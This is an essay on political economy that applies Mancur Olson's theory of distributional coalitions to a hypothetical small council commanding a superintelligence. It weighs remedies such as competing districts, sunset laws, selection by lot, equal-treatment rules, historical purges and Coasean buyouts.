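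Japan's leaders had watched Western powers humiliate China and feared that their country would be next. Olson emphasised free trade, but the fear of conquest must have made it much easier to take privileges away from so many people at once. Because free trade and this fear arrived together, the Japanese case can't show how much either would have done alone, and a body that commands superintelligence would have neither.

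### Exit, and the case against too much competition

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin objects to world government mainly because nobody could leave it. Voters, like the people at Olson's large meetings, have little reason to study the issues, but someone choosing a country to live in makes a decision that counts, and so has a reason to learn about the options. Governments that want to keep businesses and skilled workers also have to limit what they take from them. And people under a bad government can see that others live better, which Somin argues helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe.

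Somin concedes that a world government could make moving easier by removing national borders. People would then have more choice about anything that regions still decided for themselves. But moving would not free them from a rule that applied everywhere.

Hanson makes a similar point about rulers in his Overcoming Bias post on whether world government would rot. As outside competition weakens, politicians become freer to fight one another, seek rents and entrench themselves. He has since argued that war favoured large central governments, and that these slow-adapting governments now direct firms, which adapt much faster but have little legitimate influence over government. On this account, excessive regulation is a by-product of institutions built for war. If that is right, a body that inherited such institutions and never had to fight again would keep the habit of regulating without the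 danger that once justified it. Hanson's account leaves out the harms, such as pollution, that lead people to want regulation.

A dissenting reader of *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an online transcript of a conversation between two members of a discussion group, doubts that foreign competition does much to keep governments honest. The reader suggests that the United States would not be very different if no other country could compete with it, because its own politics keep it stable. This seems partly right for a democracy with regular elections, but it is less reassuring about a dozen people who choose their own successors.

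Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, worries about the opposite problem, that competition could produce a future people don't want. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers won the fights over territory, a result almost nobody chose. Assadi calls a future that comes about this way "evolutionary" and speculates about some examples. Digital minds might compete until they kept only the traits that made them good workers, and settlers in space might compete until only those who cared about spreading were left. A world government could prevent such outcomes by forbidding practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants.

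Somin and Hanson fear a ruler that faces no competition, while Assadi fears competition that nobody governs. Both fears can be reasonable, and Assadi leaves room for a compromise. Assadi does not count competition that somebody sets up for a purpose, such as businesses competing for customers under law, as an evolutionary future. A commanding body could try to set up competition among governments in the same way.

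### Competition by permission

One speaker in the *Brief Chat* imagines a coordinating body above small states in "fierce competition", preferably economic, cultural and athletic. For the commanding body, this would mean districts with their own laws, taxes and technology rules. If one district banned a useful medical treatment, people could get it in a neighboring one, and the ban would look worse every year. Kyoto's soy sauce brewers lost their monopoly in a similar way.

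But the body could always change the result. Suppose a district would lose 4 by reforming, mostly in privileges its leading families would have to give up. Without reform it will fail and lose 20, though the body could use 5 of its own resources to repair the damage. A district that expects no help will reform, because 4 is less than 20, but one that expects a rescue will do nothing. When it fails, the body will rescue it, even if it promised not to, because 5 is less than 20. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, after watching socialist governments repeatedly rescue loss-making firms.

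A foreign state may lose little when its neighbour fails, whereas a body that owns everything bears the whole loss of 20. This encompassing interest is the best reason to expect the body to look after the world, but it also makes its threats hard to believe. Its members would add to the problem if each of the twelve had a favourite district, because they would probably agree to rescue all of them, for the same reason that legislators pass one another's projects.

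Competition between districts can also break down when one of them succeeds. Suppose a reform costs a district 4 and brings in 10. If the body takes 70% of the 10, the district keeps 3, which is less than the reform cost, so it is better off without the reform. Even a body that took little might impose one district's successful rules everywhere. That would be sensible the first time, but it would leave no district with different rules to show when the imposed ones had stopped working.

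A constitution could forbid all this, but Somin is not very hopeful about such limits. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often in a crisis, and politicians tend to defend local autonomy only when it suits their party. Small yearly risks also add up. Somin considers a world democracy with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship and puts the risk over a century at 37%, but the correct figure is 63%, since 37% is the chance that the democracy survives. If a commanding body had the same 1% chance each year of taking back its districts' autonomy, the districts would have about a 5% chance of keeping it for 300 years.

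Japan's domains kept much of their autonomy for that long because they had soldiers and the shogunate could not easily have governed them all itself. Two of them then helped to destroy the shogunate. A commanding body that allowed its districts that kind of independence would create rivals to itself.

*Rival agencies* would be easier to set up. The body might have two medical agencies with separate budgets and let patients choose between them. Rivalry among human officials reveals who is hiding what, as it did for a while among Soviet firms. Rivalry between two copies of the same superintelligence with the same orders would reveal nothing, and the copies would probably give the same advice. Having two agencies would be useful only if different council members gave them different aims, so that a patient refused by one could go to the other. Each agency would then have a patron on the council,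 and closing the worse one would require a majority.

*Splitting the body* into, say, three councils of four members, each with its own territory and superintelligence, would go further. If no common authority controlled the three machines, there would be real rivals again, but also a risk of war and of Assadi's evolutionary future. If the machines all obeyed a common decision rule, the twelve members could vote to reunite whenever competition became unpleasant.

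The councils might not even need to reunite to stop competing. Somin argues that the world can manage without a single government partly because a few large powers can easily cooperate on problems such as climate change. Three councils could just as easily agree not to compete for one another's residents. Somin's example of governments limiting competition is a plan for a 15% minimum tax on multinational companies, which 140 governments endorsed, though Somin doubts that many will pass the laws it needs. By Olson's logic, fifty councils would find such an agreement much harder to reach than three would, but it would also be much harder to keep the peace between fifty superintelligences.

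*Distant settlements in space* would solve part of the credibility problem because they would be too far away to rescue quickly. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. If a settlement fifty light-years away asked for help, the body would receive the request fifty years later and help would take at least another fifty years to arrive, so no settler would count on a rescue.

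The same distance would prevent nearly all trade and migration, so the settlement could put pressure on the body only by example, and only if the members let people at home hear about it. The members would also have to decide who controlled the settlement's machine. If it obeyed standing orders from home, the settlement would inherit the old bargains, but if it obeyed the settlers, they might one day return as the rival that the body had never had. The other speaker in the *Brief Chat* wants no colonies until a world government can manage them, and members who valued their safety would probably agree.

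### Whether the machine could hold the body to its word

The members could order the superintelligence to refuse any later order to rescue a failed district or seize the gains of a successful one. But they would again have to choose between majority and unanimity, this time for repealing the ban. If a majority were enough, seven members could repeal it whenever they wanted a rescue, and if repeal had to be unanimous, one member could block help that everyone else considered urgent.

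A superintelligence would be good at deciding which failures deserved help. Human governments find it hard to separate bad luck from bad management, and failing districts usually blame something outside their control. It could pay in full for an earthquake and nothing for a collapse that the district's own monopolies had caused. The members would have to agree on that distinction in advance, preferably before they knew which districts would need help, when they would have little reason to skew it in their friends' favour.

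Guaranteeing people a way out would probably be wiser than forbidding rescues. The standing order might require the machine to move and house anyone who wished to leave a district, and to shrink the local government's budget as residents left. Officials who failed would then lose their positions without anyone going hungry. The members would face much less pressure to break such a promise, because keeping it would never require them to watch people suffer.

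Some districts would still find ways to keep people from leaving. Parents might raise children to fear the outside world, and a district could make life hard for the relatives of anyone who left. The machine could stop threats and locked gates more easily than it could stop families from pleading with someone to stay.

Even a perfect right to move would discipline only the districts. If seven members kept a treatment illegal everywhere, a patient would gain nothing by moving. Internal competition can therefore weaken coalitions only over matters that the body has agreed not to decide. Members can no longer trade those matters for votes, so members with many bargains to protect would be the least willing to give any up. The founders might be more willing, because they would not yet have made those bargains, but their successors would have to leave the districts alone for centuries, with only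 the founders' order to stop them from taking over.

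## Rules and purges that clear out coalitions from within

A founders' order to leave the districts alone is one rule meant to restrain coalitions when no outsider can. A commanding body might also set expiry dates on privileges, rotate members between posts, choose people by lot, or require every law to treat everyone alike. Rulers who found rules too slow have sometimes dismissed or killed the people in their way.

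### Expiry dates

Privileges tend to outlive the bargains that created them because somebody has to collect votes to end them. If a privilege has an expiry date, it ends unless its holder collects enough votes to keep it.

The number of privileges that build up then depends on how often renewals succeed. Suppose, as in the earlier toy model, that a new coalition forms every ten years, and that each wins a privilege that comes up for renewal every twenty years. If half of all renewals fail, a privilege lasts forty years on average, and the body ends up with about four at a time. If only a tenth fail, the average life is 200 years, and the number climbs towards twenty.

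In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general "sunset" law, which closes state agencies on a set date unless the legislature renews them. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s, but roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because reviewing the agencies took so much work. Texas kept its law and has abolished around forty agencies since 1977.

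Occupational licensing boards are closer to Olson's cartels, since they control who may enter a trade, and they have survived much better. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years of a state ceasing to license an occupation. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013. Olson's 1965 book would roughly predict this, because barbers have a much stronger reason than their customers to attend a hearing about barbers.

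Coalitions can also renew their privileges together. For decades, the United States Congress extended dozens of expiring tax breaks in a single bill, so a legislator could vote against one only by voting against them all. Members of a commanding body could combine renewals in the same way. Banning combined votes would help only a little, since members could still agree to trade votes on separate renewals.

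Expiry dates would be dangerous for orders that people depend on. If the order to feed the population lapsed every twenty years, any bloc large enough to block its renewal could demand something in return for renewing it. The body would have to exempt such orders, and the member who guards the coastline would argue that the orders protecting the coast should be exempt too.

### Rotation and selection by lot

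Rotation makes it harder to build the long relationships that coalitions rely on. A member who will direct construction in orbit for only three years can't promise a colleague favours there in ten years.

More than a dozen American states limit how long their legislators may serve. John Carey and three other political scientists surveyed legislators in all fifty states and reported in 2006 that the limits had weakened the leaders of majority parties. A critic of coalitions would welcome that result, but they also found that power had moved to governors and possibly to legislative staff. New members of a commanding body might depend less on human staff, because a superintelligence would remember how everything worked.

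A disciplined bloc could survive rotation by passing posts among its members. Frequent turnover might even help the bloc by giving it more posts to promise to junior members who voted loyally.

Choosing people by lot makes such promises worthless. Suppose a body of twelve has a committee of three that controls access to the superintelligence. A bloc of seven can take all three places if the body elects the committee. If the body draws the names at random, the bloc has about a 64% chance of a majority, and the other five members have about a 36% chance.

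Venice chose its doge by a mix of lots and votes from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The Great Council drew thirty names by lot, then cut them to nine by a second lot. Those nine elected forty people, whom a lot reduced to twelve, and the process continued this way until a final group of 41 chose the doge with at least 25 votes. Several families had tried to make the office hereditary in earlier centuries, but none succeeded under this system. But the names came only from the Great Council, so the lottery did not help families outside it.

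Florence went further by combining selection by lot with very short terms. From the fourteenth century, it drew the names of its nine leading magistrates from bags every two months. A committee decided whose names went into the bags. After Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile in 1434, his family dominated Florence for sixty years without abolishing the lottery. His supporters controlled the officials who filled the bags, and for long periods those officials put in so few names that the draw was a formality.

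A commanding body could fill vacancies by lot from the adult population. If half of the public shared the aims of a seven-member bloc, the chance that all seven successors would share them would be less than 1%. The bloc would therefore have good reason to influence who is eligible, perhaps by requiring an examination or a training course. A superintelligence could guarantee an honest draw, but that would not correct a list of eligible people that the members had already rigged.

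### Laws that must treat everyone alike

In *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), the economists James Buchanan and Roger Congleton argue that majorities do harm mainly because they can treat minorities differently from themselves. They want constitutions to forbid this, so that taxes and benefits apply to everyone on the same terms. Such a rule removes the special gain that makes a coalition worth organising.

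Suppose seven members of a commanding body take 12 units from each of the other five, and a third of the 60 units is wasted. The seven share the remaining 40 and gain about 5.7 each. If the law must treat all twelve alike, each member pays 5 to raise the same 60 units and gets back about 3.3. Even the seven would lose, so no member has a reason to propose the transfer.

Some of the worst privileges in Olson's examples could not have existed under such a rule. One, described by Econlib, was South Africa's Colour Bar, which white workers had lobbied for and which limited how many African and Asian workers mine owners could hire. Olson reported that some black workers earned less than a tenth of what white workers earned for slightly different jobs that needed about the same skill.

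The rule has also worked in practice, at least for a while. In the early nineteenth century, an American company usually needed its own act of the state legislature to become a corporation, and the act sometimes gave it a local monopoly. From the middle of the century, many state constitutions banned these special laws. Anyone who met standard conditions could then form a corporation, so legislators could no longer sell incorporation as a favour.

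State legislatures soon found a way around bans on laws for particular cities. Ohio's legislature sorted cities into population classes so narrow that each of the largest cities had its own, then passed "general" laws that applied to one class at a time. The state's supreme court allowed this until 1902.

Woodruff makes the same objection to Olson, accusing him of assuming that a law with impartial wording is impartial. American social security taxes, for example, applied at the time only to the first $80,000 of income, so a rule that was the same for everyone took a smaller share of income from the rich. In a commanding body, a member might propose a ban on building wherever a certain seal breeds, knowing that the seal breeds on only one beach.

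A superintelligence could catch this by working out who would gain from each proposal. But nearly every law affects some people more than others. A ban on a dangerous drug, for example, restricts only people who want to take it. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and if the members keep that decision for themselves, seven of them can classify the seals as a matter of principle.

Equal treatment among the members would do nothing for anyone else, because twelve members could treat one another as equals while dividing up what everyone else had. Olson argued that once even a government's opponents have secure property rights, other citizens will have them too. Woodruff replies that the American Constitution gave no such protection to slaves or married women.

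### Broader coalitions

The body could instead keep its coalitions but make them broader, so that each bears more of the damage it does. Olson's Swedish example relied on this breadth. According to Econlib, he pointed out that practically all unionised manual workers in Sweden belonged to one large organisation. But in 1983 the metalworkers' union and the engineering employers left the central wage negotiations and made their own deal, presumably because each expected to do better outside them.

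A commanding body could prevent this kind of departure by raising the number of votes it requires. If it requires seven votes out of twelve, a ruling bloc gains from a transfer until the waste reaches about 1.7 times the amount the bloc takes. If it requires ten, that limit falls to 1.2 times. But any three members could then block a reform, so the body would waste less but be more prone to paralysis.

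### Stalin's terror

Terror restrains officials faster than most rules do. In *The Causes of Post-Communist Economic Decline*, published by Project Syndicate, Olson argues that terror had limited collusion among Soviet managers. "Rot set in when terror subsided," he writes, though the managers took years to collude successfully. He attributes the earlier restraint to general fear and does not mention any particular purge.

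Fear could break up coalitions by making conspirators betray one another. Suppose ten managers agree to hide what their factories can produce, and each has a 5% chance every year of denouncing the rest, out of fear or ambition. The agreement has about an 8% chance of lasting five years. If the terror ends and each manager's yearly chance of denouncing the rest falls to 0.5%, the agreement's chance of lasting five years rises to about 78%.

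Soviet records list about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone. Many of the victims were peasants or members of national minorities who had nothing to do with running industry. The economic benefit of the terror is doubtful, since ministries obstructed the planners even under Stalin and, as Harrison points out, growth continued for decades after the terror ended.

Stalin's purges may also have created the next generation of entrenched officials, by giving the victims' successors a motive to stay together for the rest of their careers. Atwood argues in the blog post *The 1937 Trap* that the people promoted into the victims' jobs had every reason to prevent another purge. Leonid Brezhnev rose at that time. In 1965, soon after he became leader, "stability of cadres" became official policy, meaning officials could expect to keep their posts.

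### The Cultural Revolution and a bloodless replacement

According to Woodruff, Olson's last book treats the Cultural Revolution, which Mao Zedong began in 1966, as a substitute for foreign conquest. In this view, it broke up the interest groups that might have blocked the market reforms of Deng Xiaoping, who came to power after Mao's death.

*Bending the Arc of Chinese History* (Walder 2016) supports a version of this claim with much more evidence. Students and workers seized government offices, and junior officials turned on their superiors. By the end of 1966 the Communist Party's civilian organisations had stopped working throughout the country. The army took over in 1968, and in some provinces the new authorities sent up to 70% of officials to rural camps. Rebuilding began in 1972 but set off new struggles, in which Deng himself lost office in 1976. At the end of the decade, the returning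 officials could not defend old privileges. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, ministries and security services that had gone almost forty years without a major purge obstructed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

Walder considers the purge only one of four important differences. The other three were that Deng had much more authority than Gorbachev, China's backwardness made reform seem more urgent, and Mao's quarrel with the Soviet Union had led to better relations with the West. The last two depended on other countries, and a commanding body could not compare itself with other countries or trade with them.

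Woodruff rejects Olson's version outright. If the Cultural Revolution had cleared away the lobbies, China should afterwards have had less inflation and wasteful investment than Brezhnev's Soviet Union, but it had more. Specialists on China also dispute the claim that its state industries had become too weak to resist reform or lobby for money. Walder finds that power moved from central ministries to local governments, which could keep revenue from local businesses and so supported markets. Woodruff and Walder may both be partly right. In that case, the purge changed which groups were strong, and China was lucky that the new ones stood to gain from reform.

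No defensible policy could include a purge like the Cultural Revolution. Estimates of the deaths range from several hundred thousand to about two million. It also badly damaged education and scientific research, and in 1978 China's premier, Hua Guofeng, said that it had cost 100 billion yuan of industrial output and brought the economy to the brink of collapse.

China went through another clear-out after the Cultural Revolution. Many of the officials in office by the early 1980s owed their promotion to it, and Deng Xiaoping replaced them peacefully. *Laying Off Old Guards to Rebuild State Capacity* (Guo and Deng, 2024) reports that provinces changed 30% to 45% of their officials between 1982 and 1984, about four times the usual rate. The newcomers had two and a half more years of schooling on average. The paper compares provinces before and after the change and estimates that a 1% increase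 in the intensity of replacement raised a province's output by 1.3%. The effect lasted for four decades and accounts for about 18% of the present gap between provinces with high and low replacement.

This is the most encouraging result for any kind of turnover discussed here, and it involved no killing. Guo and Deng also found that the two groups of provinces had followed similar trends before 1982, which makes it more plausible that turnover caused the later difference. But China has only about thirty provinces, and those that replaced more officials may also have gained more from the market reforms of the same years. Guo and Deng attribute much of the benefit to better-educated officials. If that is the reason, the study provides little evidence about the effects of breaking up coalitions, and a body with a superintelligent adviser would gain much less from educated newcomers.

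### The end of the Janissaries

The Ottoman sultan Mahmud II carried out a purge that fits Olson's theory more closely, because he destroyed a single organised group, the Janissaries, who had once been the empire's elite infantry. By the nineteenth century, according to Greece 2021's *The annihilation of the infantry of the Janissaries*, the empire was paying for an army that barely existed and had to hire mercenaries to fight. People who never went to war held the pay tickets. In 1807 the Janissaries helped overthrow a sultan who was building a modern army, and in 1821 they stopped Mahmud from sending a large force against the Greek revolt.

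Mahmud prepared for years by placing loyal men in important posts. In June 1826, when the Janissaries mutinied against new European-style drills, his artillery broke open the gate of their barracks in Istanbul and set the building on fire. Perhaps two or three thousand men were inside. Special courts then sentenced others in the streets, some for offences twenty years old. The government promised to keep honouring the Janissaries' pay tickets, then punished people who came to collect.

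Estimates of the death toll range from under 1,000 to 20,000. The British ambassador thought the government had executed about 6,000 people, besides those who died in the barracks. The government also drove around 20,000 porters and other supposed sympathisers out of the capital, and persecuted the Bektashi religious order because of its links with the corps.

Dunn (2023), in *Ottomans Suppress the Janissary Revolt*, credits the purge with opening the way for Mahmud's reforms of the army and civil government. But the army was slow to benefit. Russia defeated the empire in 1829, and Egypt's governor defeated it in 1832 and 1839. Bosnian and Albanian rebels also cited the destruction of the corps among their reasons for revolt.

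Historians disagree about what Mahmud destroyed. Executed Today, a history blog, mentions a rival view that the Janissaries had come to represent artisans and guilds. Olson would still have called them a distributional coalition. But if this view is right, they were also a check on the sultan, and nobody replaced them in that role.

### Nobody above the members

Mahmud had artillerymen, marines and several thousand theological students who would fight the Janissaries for him. Mao, Stalin and Deng likewise outranked most of the people they removed. A body of twelve equal members has nobody who outranks the others, and a superintelligence that follows their votes cannot take that role. If seven members order it to remove the other five, the seven end their opponents' bargains but keep their own.

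The members could give one person the power to dismiss the rest, but that person might soon be the only one with real power. *The USSR*, an article on whether the Soviet Union was an oligarchy or a dictatorship, describes how Stalin slowly gained control of the Politburo. His opponents on the party's right still sat on it in 1930, and he did not get rid of everyone who might dare to oppose him until the purges of 1936–38. Nikita Khrushchev nearly lost power to a group of opponents in 1957. He did not have them killed, and four years later he was still trying to have their leaders expelled from the party. Stalin no longer had to bargain with his colleagues once he could purge them, but Khrushchev lacked that power and had to keep bargaining.

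Ancient Athens let citizens remove one of their equals without bloodshed. Once a year, they could vote to hold an ostracism, in which at least 6,000 of them scratched names on pieces of pottery. The person with the most votes left the city for ten years but kept his property. Ostracism removed about a dozen leading politicians in the fifth century BCE. According to Plutarch, Hyperbolus hoped to see either Nicias or Alcibiades exiled around 416 BCE, but the two rivals combined their followers and exiled him instead. The Athenians never used the procedure again.

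Random dismissal would be harder to manipulate. If the machine removed three of the twelve members by lot every ten years, a bloc of seven would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one member and perhaps its majority. Unlike in a violent purge, nobody would choose whom to remove, and nobody would be killed. But the lottery would remove the body's best members as often as its worst, and it would fail if the remaining nine could choose the replacements.

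### Olson's hope from ideas

Olson ended *The Rise and Decline of Nations* with a more peaceful suggestion. Woodruff quotes his hope that, if people accepted the book's argument, democracies would "simply repeal all special-interest legislation or regulation". But by Olson's own account, voters have little reason to study trade policy, and lobbies can count on their ignorance.

Thatcher's Britain gave the idea some support, since voters there backed a government that took on powerful groups. Rosser notes that Olson mostly avoided the subject in later work, but thinks it probably helped make him more confident in democracy. According to Woodruff, Olson had by his last book put his hope in elites, who have more reason than ordinary voters to learn how collective action goes wrong. Woodruff considers this a disguised argument for enlightened dictatorship.

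The members of a commanding body would be a very small elite, and a superintelligence could quickly teach them everything in Olson's books. Even so, in the earlier example of twelve oversized projects, each member could see exactly how much the whole body was losing and would still do worse by cutting back alone. Knowledge could help the members design a joint agreement, but it would equally help seven of them design a better way to exploit the other five.

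It might still change what they wanted. A member who had thought of a privilege as conservation might be ashamed to learn how many people it harmed. Shame has influenced rulers before, but it seems a weak basis for several centuries of government, especially since members who feel no shame would have an advantage in bargaining.

### Secure rights

Olson's last book gives more weight to institutions. Rosser describes it as partly a debate with the economist Douglass North, whose emphasis on property rights and enforceable contracts Olson came to accept. Econlib quotes Olson calling individual rights "essential" to the gains from complicated, long-term transactions. He thought such rights were most likely to appear when several groups of similar strength overthrew an autocrat together. None could expect to become the next autocrat, so all wanted limits on whoever governed.

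The founders of a commanding body might be in a similar position. Their fear of one another would probably lead them to protect members well, but it would give them no reason to protect outsiders who could not threaten them.

Secure rights also conflict with any plan to clear out old privileges. A member who has held a veto over the coast for sixty years, and has planned a life around it, will call it a right, just as the owner of a taxi licence or a member of a guild would. The body protects the bargains that are slowing it down if it treats every established claim as secure, but no member's rights are safe if a majority can cancel any claim it calls a privilege. Olson wanted both secure property and the repeal of special favours, which is possible only if someone impartial decides which claims are rights and which are favours.

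### Rules fixed at the founding

Members who already have privileges are the wrong people to draw that line. They would also have to adopt the expiry dates, lotteries and equal-treatment rules that would take those privileges away, so the best time to adopt such rules is before anyone knows who will benefit from breaking them.

The earlier transfer, in which seven members gain about 5.7 each and five lose 12 each, shows why. A founder who has no idea whether they will be in a future bloc of seven has seven chances in twelve of gaining and five in twelve of losing, for an average loss of about 1.7. All twelve founders should therefore vote to ban such transfers. Once a bloc of seven exists, its members know they will gain, and they have the votes to repeal the ban.

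A superintelligence could keep enforcing the ban against later blocs if the founders had written it into the decision rule the machine obeys. If it had also questioned the founders at length about how to interpret their rules in unusual cases, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, it could deal with evasions like Ohio's and stop blocs from disguising laws that serve their own interests as laws about something else.

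Such a machine would supply an authority above the coalitions, which a body of equals lacks. But that authority would belong to the founders, who might have died centuries earlier and could not learn anything new. A machine that applied the views of America's founders would still deny married women their property. The founders of a commanding body would also know some things about their own future, so one who already controlled the machine's hardware could insist on a rule that protected existing control.

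Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that stable institutions with badly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's whole future. They point out that an institution could make itself stable for only a few decades at first, and extend that period as its members became surer of what they wanted. This approach is sensible for most purposes but works less well for rules against coalitions, because the people who would decide whether to extend the rules are the ones the rules restrain.

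How much this matters depends on how likely the founders are to be right. Suppose a good rule brings a benefit of 1 a year and a bad one does harm of 3 a year. If nobody can change the rules, both last 300 years. If the members can change them, suppose they repeal a bad rule after 30 years, but a coalition destroys a good one after 100.

| Chance that the rule is good | Expected value if nobody can change it | Expected value if members can change it |
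|---|---|---|
| 70% | −60 | 43 |
| 80% | 60 | 62 |
| 90% | 180 | 81 |

With these invented numbers, founders should make a rule permanent only if they are more than about 80% sure of it. They might reasonably be that sure about choosing committees by lot, since a random draw does limited harm even if it is unnecessary. They should be much less sure about a permanent list of which privileges count as rights.

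Delaying changes is a compromise between the two. The American Constitution's 27th Amendment postpones any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next election, so they cannot be certain of receiving a rise they vote for. A commanding body could let its members change the founding rules by an ordinary majority, but make each change take effect only thirty years later. If 5% of seats changed hands each year, a member would have about a one in five chance of still being there, and would have to judge the change almost as a founder would. The delay might not work if medicine ended ageing, because the same seven members could wait out the thirty years together. And if the founding rule was a deadly mistake, people would go on dying of it for three decades after everyone had agreed to change it.

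## Whether a superintelligence could help buy coalitions out

Members who would never vote to abolish their own privileges might still sell them. Suppose one member's veto over building on the coast is worth 10 to its holder and costs ten other members 4 each, or 40 in total. If the ten paid the holder 25 to give up the veto, the holder would gain 15 and the ten would gain 15 between them. Any price between 10 and 40 leaves both sides better off, so the veto could be removed without a purge or a lottery.

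The same reasoning applies to every privilege that harms others more than it benefits its holders. If a deal that suits everyone always exists, a good enough negotiator should find it, and a superintelligence would be a better negotiator than any human.

### The Coase theorem

This argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1960 about disputes between neighbours, such as when a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) states what economists now call the Coase theorem with five conditions: property rights are perfect, contracts are perfectly enforceable, bargaining costs nothing, everyone knows what everyone else wants, and the parties are rational. Under these conditions, who starts out with a right affects who ends up richer but not how efficient the outcome is.

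Medema (2020) remarks that nearly any economist could state the Coase theorem, but that they would disagree about its assumptions and claims. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, write that nobody has proved it in full generality.

The theorem underlies the view that political bargaining produces every useful deal, a view Olson rejected. If it were right, coalitions in a commanding body would still fight over shares but would not cause sclerosis.

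One of his counterexamples is a deal that would cost very little to arrange. He cites estimates that new immigrants from poor countries earned about 55% as much as Americans of the same age, sex and schooling, although average incomes in their home countries were a tenth or a fifth of the American level. Rich countries could admit many more migrants, give existing citizens half of the increase in the migrants' incomes, and leave both groups better off, but they don't. A defender of the theorem can reply that some hidden cost must outweigh the gain, but the same reply could be used to explain away any waste.

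### Why people leave such deals unmade

Even modest bargaining costs can prevent a deal if people have to pay them before the talks begin. In the coast example, the holder expects to gain 15 from a deal that would create 30 in total, so the holder will stay away if preparing for the talks costs 18. The others could offer to refund the 18, but Anderlini and Felli (2001), in *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem*, point out that they would have to negotiate the refund too, which would have its own costs.

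Buyers may also not know the lowest price the seller would accept. Say the ten members think there is a 75% chance that the veto is worth 10 to its holder and a 25% chance that it is worth 35. An offer of 36 always succeeds and leaves them 4. An offer of 11 succeeds three times in four and leaves them 29 when it does, for an average of about 22. They will offer 11, so a quarter of the time they will miss a deal that would have helped both sides. As Ellingsen and Paltseva note, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that hidden information can make some losses of this kind unavoidable.

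Some buyers can also leave the others to pay. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that in a voluntary deal, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. Suppose the deal is worth 4 to each of the ten members and the holder asks for 19. If all ten share the price, each pays 1.9 and gains 2.1. But a member who stays away while the others pay gains the full 4. Five members are enough to cover the price, at 3.8 each, so members have a reason to drop out until only five remain, each gaining just 0.2.

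If attending the talks costs each member 0.3, even the five would lose by going. Every member does better by staying away, whatever the others do, so the deal fails. The holder could make the deal work by asking for 17, but each member would still want to be one of the five who pay nothing. This matches Dixit and Olson's general finding that very small costs can prevent an efficient outcome.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested this kind of game in the laboratory and found that groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson predicted, especially with more players. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate.

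Shutting out people who don't pay may not solve the problem either. Ellingsen and Paltseva imagine two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But if one family refuses, the other does best to buy the poor cable and sell access later for 10. The family that refused then gains 10, and the family that bought the cable gains 5. *Confining the Coase Theorem*, a later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen that uses a different model of negotiation, finds that two parties always reach an efficient deal, but that three or more may not if they are free to stay away, so a body of twelve could face this problem.

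Daron Acemoglu's 2003 paper *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* identifies an obstacle that matters even more for rulers, which is that no higher authority can make them keep a promise. Suppose a veto is worth 1 a year to a member who expects to serve for thirty years, and the majority offers 2 a year for it. If there is a 10% chance each year that the majority will stop paying, the member can expect only about ten payments, totaling 20. The veto is worth 30, so the member refuses. The majority could pay everything at once, but the member might then join a new majority and vote the veto back.

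*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment on this obstacle. Players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better outcomes, even when only some of them could make binding commitments.

### What the machine could fix

AI should make negotiation much cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to reduce the cost of learning what people want, enforcing contracts and verifying identities, though they write about markets and set superintelligence aside. Obadia (2026), in a research programme document for the British agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" such costs. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines agents for 10,000 residents forming a coalition in a nanosecond and naming the price at which the residents would accept a factory's pollution. Tests so far are much more modest. In one, described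 in Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions for people at an event.

Twelve members can already talk to one another easily, so they would gain less from AI help with bargaining than a town would. It might even prolong their disputes. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people usually want to finish bargaining because it takes up their time, while an AI agent can keep going for much longer. A member who left the bargaining to an agent could hold out for years without inconvenience.

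One of Krier's two remedies for sellers who name absurd prices is to have neighbours privately enter the lowest price they would accept, which software then turns into a single offer with a common price. Krier argues that exaggerating would only put the deal at risk, but the person whose figure sets the price could also gain from it. If three owners would accept 4, 6 and 10, and all must agree, the common price has to be at least 10. The third owner could get more by claiming 12 if the buyer can afford it. In a group as small as a commanding body, a given member's figure would often be the one that sets the price.

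The other remedy is to charge members a yearly fee based on the price they name for their veto. At 4%, a member who claims 50 for a veto worth 10 pays 2 a year, and after five years has paid as much as the veto is worth. A member who admits that it is worth 10 pays 0.4 a year. If members also have to sell at the price they name, they have a reason not to name too low a price. The superintelligence would not need to investigate anyone's motives, but members with vetoes would have to vote for a fee that they would then pay.

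The machine could counter free riding by collecting pledges that take effect only if all ten members sign, so that one refusal would end the deal. But the other nine would still gain from buying the veto without the member who refused, at about 2.1 each, so someone who expected them to try again would refuse and wait. The pledges work only if the machine would block a second attempt. It is simpler to make everyone pay. Dixit and Olson themselves outline a kind of coercion that restores efficiency, and a majority of a commanding body could take the price from the common budget without the superintelligence's help.

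A superintelligence would help most by preventing broken promises. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an AI system with the power to enforce a compromise. In the coast example, such a system could transfer the payment and cancel the veto at the same moment. It could then continue yearly payments no matter which faction held a majority, and refuse to restore the veto unless the buyers agreed.

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, concedes that a ruler "can always renege". He hopes that public prices and automatic audits would make it politically damaging for rulers to take what they had agreed to leave alone. This deterrent works best where voters can punish rulers. If nobody outside the commanding body could remove its members, the only protection would be a machine whose decision rule required it to refuse a majority's order to break the deal.

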